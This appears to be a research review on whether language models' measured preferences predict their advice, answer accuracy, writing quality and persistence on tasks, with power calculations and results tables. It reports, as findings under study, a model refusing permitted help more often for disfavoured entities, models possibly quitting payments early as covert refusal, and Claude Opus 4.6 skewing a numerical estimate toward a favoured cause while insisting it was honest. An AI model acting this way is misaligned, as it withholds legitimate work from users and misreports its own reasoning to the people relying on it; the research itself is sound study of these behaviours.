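*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) is a small precedent for measuring an outcome in more than one format. It first had GPT-5.4 play 50 characters and choose one of three ways to handle emotions in each of 500 scenarios, then had the model rate how likely the character was to use each one. More conscientious characters expressed their real feelings less in both formats, with a correlation of −0.52 in the ratings, so that relationship evidently didn't depend on forced choice.

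A fair test also has to account for how much data each measure uses. If each pairwise score rests on hundreds of answers and each rating on five, pairwise comparison may predict better just because its scores are less noisy. The researcher could run two tests. One would give every format the same amount of data, to show which predicts best for that amount. The other would repeat each measurement and correct for noise, to show which would predict best with unlimited data.

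### How many entities the test needs

Suppose pairwise scores correlate with the advice at 0.90 and ratings correlate with it at 0.85. To check whether this gap could be due to chance, the researcher needs a test that accounts for both correlations using the same entities and advice. The psychologist James Steiger described such tests in 1980. Contreras used one to compare the correlations of 0.53 and 0.18, and with 25 models even that larger gap was only just significant (*p* = 0.042).

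Call the two correlations with the advice *a* and *b*, and the correlation between the two predictors *r*. The first step is to calculate how strongly chance errors in *a* and *b* go together:

*c* = [*r*(1 − *a*² − *b*²) − ½*ab*(1 − *a*² − *b*² − *r*²)] / [(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)].

The second step puts the correlations on a scale where their errors have roughly constant size, using *z*(*a*) = ½ ln((1 + *a*)/(1 − *a*)). With *n* entities, the test statistic is

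*Z* = (*z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*)) × √((*n* − 3)/(2 − 2*c*)),

and a value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

If the predictors correlate at 0.91, as pairwise scores and rankings did for two of Slama and colleagues' models, *c* is 0.0359/0.0527 = 0.68. The transformed correlations, 1.472 and 1.256, differ by 0.216. With 36 entities, *Z* is 0.216 × √(33/0.64) = 1.55 and *p* is 0.12, so 36 entities are too few to show which method predicts better at these correlations.

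The observed gap would be significant with 56 entities. But if 0.90 and 0.85 are the true correlations, a study of 56 entities has only an even chance of finding a significant difference, because the observed gap will be smaller than the true one about half the time. The chance would be about 61% with all 72 of Slama and colleagues' entities, and an 80% chance would require 111. (Steiger preferred to replace *a* and *b* with their average when calculating *c*, which raises the 56 to 57 and the 111 to 114.)

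The required number depends heavily on the size of the gap. The table assumes that the predictors still correlate at 0.91.

| Correlations with the advice | Entities for the observed gap to be significant | Entities for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 18 | 33 |
| 0.90 and 0.85 | 56 | 111 |
| 0.90 and 0.88 | About 300 | About 600 |

Using the same entities for both methods greatly reduces the number needed for the gap to be significant. If the correlations of 0.90 and 0.85 came from two separate sets, *c* would be zero and each set would need 168 entities.

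The formula is for ordinary correlations between scores. Rank correlations this high vary more from sample to sample, so a study that uses Spearman's rho would need more entities. A study could also estimate the uncertainty by resampling the entities many times and recalculating both correlations each time. Testing five models on the same 72 entities gives less information than testing one model on 360, because models tend to like the same entities.

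A study with 111 entities would have 6,105 pairs, so asking about each pair twice in each order would take 24,420 queries per model. Ranking could be harder to scale up, because a researcher might have to combine rankings of shorter lists. The test would then be weaker evidence of how well a ranking of the whole list predicts advice.

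## Do measured preferences predict how well a model works

A model could favour a charity by recommending it or by doing better work when the charity stands to gain. Users would have trouble noticing the difference in quality, because a slightly worse essay doesn't look biased. So far, experiments have found that preferences have little or no effect on the quality of models' work. However, in one experiment, models tried longer to send money to recipients they liked.

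### Answering questions for a cause

Slama and colleagues tested their five models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In the prompt, a user in an online competition needs one more right answer to win $1,000 and plans to donate the money to a named entity. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on 9,427 questions for each of the 72 entities, then correlated it with the pairwise preference scores. They repeated the test on a second set of 3,270 questions.

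| Correlation between preference and accuracy | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,427 questions | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.64 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| 3,270 questions | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.59 | −0.29 | 0.07 |

Models B and C were more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred. Model D was less accurate in that case, though this result was significant only on the smaller set. Models A and E showed no significant relationship. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect in two of the five models would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

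Accuracy hardly varied with preference, despite the high correlations for Models B and C. Model C was right 88.9% of the time for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 answers in 9,427. A user's choice of entity would therefore change whether the answer was right for about one question in 150. The correlation can still be high because each entity's accuracy is an average over thousands of questions, with little noise to obscure a small difference.

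When the researchers didn't start the answer for the model, Models C, D and E sometimes refused to help. Model C refused more often for entities it ranked low, and was more likely to object that helping would be cheating. Model D refused more often for entities it ranked high. This is puzzling because Model D's donation advice followed its preferences as closely as any model's.

The researchers also tried longer tasks in which the models could use a web browser and run code. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. Each model did every task five times for each of its five most preferred and five least preferred entities. Preference made no significant difference for any model.

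The tests on GAIA and Cybench could have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ, which was less than one percentage point. If a model solves about half the tasks, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points on GAIA and 10 on Cybench. The researchers also found no evidence that preference mattered less on these longer tasks than on BoolQ, so the results don't show that the effect disappears on harder tasks.

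### Writing for a prize

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman gave models the same task and varied only what success would pay for. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, but none of the strongest available at the time.

1. They measured each model's preferences in four areas. Three were about saving lives, by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was about political policies. The fitted Thurstone scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.
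2. They paired an outcome from the top third of a model's ranking with one from the bottom third of the same ranking.
3. The model did the same writing task twice, once for each outcome. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund the outcome if the text won a competition.
4. Three other language models judged which text was better. They saw the texts in both orders but didn't see the outcomes.

This produced 8,400 pairs of texts, divided equally among essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The top row of the table shows how often the text for the preferred outcome won. The other rows show three further comparisons on the same tasks.

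| Text whose wins are counted | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome (against a low-ranked one) | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort (against no appeal) | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer (against "skilled") | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause (against no cause) | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

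The average of 51.2% has a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, which is consistent with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant advantage for the preferred outcome. An appeal for effort produced a significant improvement in 25 of the 28.

Without the other rows, the 51.2% would be hard to interpret. The appeal for effort made the texts better and the judges noticed, so the models didn't always write as well as they could, and the judges could tell better texts from worse ones. Telling a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled" also improved the texts, so the experiment could detect the effect of a small change in wording. The harmful causes, such as research into biological weapons, made the texts worse. They appeared in the same kind of competition prompt as the preferred outcomes, so the models can't have been ignoring what the prize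 would pay for.

These comparisons don't show that a good outcome can make a model write better. Developers train models to follow instructions, including appeals for effort, and to avoid helping with harmful projects. In this experiment, the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better texts than a competition with nothing at stake. *Artificial Effort* (2026) similarly reports that verbal offers of money had no effect on models' performance.

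Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations:

- **Room for improvement.** Texts for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons with texts from the ordinary prompt, which the appeal for effort had easily beaten.
- **Time to think.** Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.
- **Strength of preference.** Larger gaps between the two outcomes' scores didn't reliably lead to more wins for the preferred outcome.

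The preferred outcome did win 57.3% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. Ackerman attributes this to models doing worse work for policies they ranked very low, rather than better work for those they ranked high. Several models' lowest-ranked policies included a national ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty. Strong dislike may therefore lower quality much as a harmful cause does, although this pattern comes from a small part of the data.

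The main result is also consistent with a small effect. The top of the interval is a win rate of 53.6%, which under Thurstone's simplest model implies a quality gap about an eighth as large as the one the appeal for effort produced. All these percentages exclude ties, and the judges reached a decision on only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison.

An effect as small as the one in Model C's BoolQ answers would be almost impossible to detect in this experiment. On a bell curve, going from 88.9% to 89.5% is a shift of about 0.03 standard deviations. A shift of that size in writing quality would produce a win rate of about 51%. The conversion is crude, because answering questions and writing essays are different skills, but it shows that the two studies don't contradict each other.

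### Persisting with a payment

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, measured persistence instead of quality. They told Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to send 0.01 bitcoin to a recipient, but the payment tool always returned an error. The recipients included the Humane League (an animal charity), the Trump Campaign and the Chinese Communist Party. They ran each model 50 times per recipient and counted how many times it tried to send the money before giving up. In one run, Claude tried three times to pay the Humane League, waiting longer after each failure, and then asked the user what to do next.

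The researchers also asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how much it would like $10 to go to each recipient. They averaged 50 ratings per recipient and correlated the averages with the number of attempts.

| Model | Correlation between rating and attempts | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | −0.02 to 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | −0.10 to 0.76 |

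The intervals are wide because the researchers had few recipients to compare. The calculation assumes 16 for Claude and Gemini and 15 for GPT-5.5, after removing those that a model always refused to pay. If the measured correlations are accurate, the ratings account for 38% of the variation in Claude's persistence and 18% of the variation in Gemini's. All three correlations are positive, which is some evidence of a real relationship, but the researchers call the experiment exploratory.

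Some of the averages are also unreliable. GPT-5.5 refused to pay two American political recipients in 47 of 50 runs, so its average for each comes from only three runs. The researchers capped runs at 300 turns, which cut off about 12% of Gemini's runs and understates how long it persisted for some recipients.

Persistence depended on more than the recipient. When the models could choose whom to pay, Claude and Gemini tried more often than for any assigned recipient, including the ones they tended to choose. Gemini was still trying at the 300-turn limit in 68% of the runs where it had a choice, after about 149 attempts. Having a choice evidently affected Gemini's behaviour in a way that the ratings don't capture.

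Giving up early may also be a mild form of refusal. All three models refused to pay a "Hamas-linked Charity", and the researchers removed refusals from the analysis. But a model that is wary of a recipient might agree to pay and then stop as soon as it has a plausible reason. Its low number of attempts would reflect caution about the payment rather than less effort on the task.

### Does the difference come from the measure, the behaviour or the task?

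The payment experiment differs from the writing experiment in at least three ways, so a comparison of the two can't show which one matters.

| | BoolQ | Writing | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference measure | Pairwise choices | Pairwise choices | Ratings from 0 to 100 |
| How the work benefits the entity | A right answer wins money for it | The best text wins funding | The task is to pay it |
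| Behaviour measured | Accuracy | Judged quality | Number of attempts |
| Relationship with preference | Under one point, in two of five models | None detected | Correlations of 0.42 to 0.62 |

The preference measure is the least likely explanation. Zhou and Ackerman took their outcomes from opposite ends of each ranking, so small errors in the order wouldn't matter. Many of the pairs also differed in the number of lives saved, and ratings would almost certainly put saving 1,000 people above saving one, as the pairwise choices did.

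Better elicitation can reveal a weak relationship between preference and quality more clearly, but it can't create one. If the true correlation is 0.10, removing all the noise from the preference measure could raise the observed correlation to 0.10 at most.

A more plausible explanation is that persistence is a series of choices, which preference measures often predict well. After every failed payment, a model has to choose whether to continue. Betley and colleagues also had models rate 100 leisure activities and, in separate prompts, pick "at random" between two of them for a group of friends. The ratings correlated at 0.46 to 0.82 with how often a model picked each activity. When the models had a coin-flip tool, the correlations fell to about zero.

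Those ratings may partly reflect a model's estimate of what is good for the user. Claude Opus 4.8's choices correlated slightly more strongly with its ratings of how good an activity would be for the user (0.54) than with its ratings of how much it would like the activity (0.46). For most of the other models, the liking ratings predicted choices better.

Preferences also seem to affect which work a model takes on. Wang and colleagues found that models were more likely to choose the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. These results are based on which task the models chose, so they don't show whether the models did the tedious work less well.

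Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, discusses a similar experiment in which models could end a conversation with a special command. They were more likely to end the kinds of conversation that they reported made them less happy, although the strength of the relationship varied between models. Williams points out that the models may have learned which topics are inappropriate, which could explain both the reports and the decisions to stop. Such learning could also explain payments to controversial recipients.

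The task may also matter, because sending money benefits the recipient directly, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning a prize. A good test would vary the behaviour and the task separately. For example, a model could write either a fundraising appeal for a charity or an unrelated essay that could win a prize for the same charity. In both cases, the researcher would measure the quality of the text and how many times the model chose to revise it.

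### Why preferences might not affect quality

One explanation is that helpfulness training, which teaches models to do good work for every user, may outweigh a slight preference for one charity over another. If so, Slama and colleagues suggest, preferences could appear in models with weaker helpfulness training, or in tasks where it is unclear what would help the user. The appeal for effort shows that models don't always do their best work, but helpfulness training could still lead them to work to the same ordinary standard for every user.

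In an online discussion of the writing experiment, one critic asked whether models without this later training would show a link between preferences and effort, which nobody had tested. Ackerman replied that there was little reason to expect such models to act on their preferences any more than trained ones do. If they did, it would support the masking explanation, but testing this would require a task that these models could do without being trained to follow instructions.

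Another explanation is that the rankings reflect associations that don't motivate the model. A model may have learned that people speak more highly of one charity than another, and use this when asked to choose, without being inclined to work harder for that charity. This fits the strong results for advice and the weak ones for quality. If it is right, preferences should matter when a task calls for a judgement about an entity but not when the entity only receives the prize, even with weaker helpfulness training.

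Williams also distinguishes scores that summarise choices from internal states that cause them. An accurate Thurstone fit shows only that the scores summarise the choices well. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause and found a pattern of internal activity in Gemma-3-27B that tracked its choices between tasks. By adding the pattern to the model's activity on one task's description and subtracting it on the other's, they could move the chance of choosing a task from about 1% to 99%.

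This is evidence of an internal state that can influence choices, but it may be only part of the mechanism. Williams notes that removing the pattern left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and that adding it had no effect in a larger Qwen model. A state that influences choices also doesn't necessarily influence effort. If the associations don't motivate the model, strengthening the pattern for an entity should change how often the model chooses it but not how well the model works for it. If helpfulness training is masking a motive, strengthening the pattern enough might also improve the work.

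The incentives may also have been too weak, or the models may not have believed them. A critic in the discussion suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the models' work had changed when the same kind of prompt named a harmful cause, and that their written reasoning showed belief much more often than suspicion. The first point is weaker than it seems, because a model could react to the mention of a biological weapon without believing that anyone would fund it.

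Another experiment by Betley and colleagues is better evidence that models respond to promised donations. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that would fund the good cause. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million while insisting that it was being honest.

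A promised donation can therefore influence a model's answer, at least when one cause is plainly good, the other is plainly bad, and the answer directly decides between them. It may have less influence when the model can only improve its chance of winning a competition of unknown size. If weak incentives explain the writing results, the texts should improve when the benefit is larger, more certain or more believable. Larger preference gaps didn't reliably improve them, but the researchers didn't vary the chance of winning.

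Realistic incentives are hard to design. One commenter proposed a prompt in which a student needs help with a class to start a career saving giant pandas, but noted that this would test how much the model values the student's career, not how much it values a panda. More realistic prompts could also reveal what the researchers want to see, and Ackerman warned that models will pick up on such cues.

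Another commenter pointed to *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models' reports of motivation with their choices of task, and measures performance separately. Ackerman replied that this work varies the task, whereas the writing experiment varies only the outcome. A model's report that it likes a task may be a prediction that it will do the task well, so a link between reported liking and performance wouldn't show that liking the task caused better performance.
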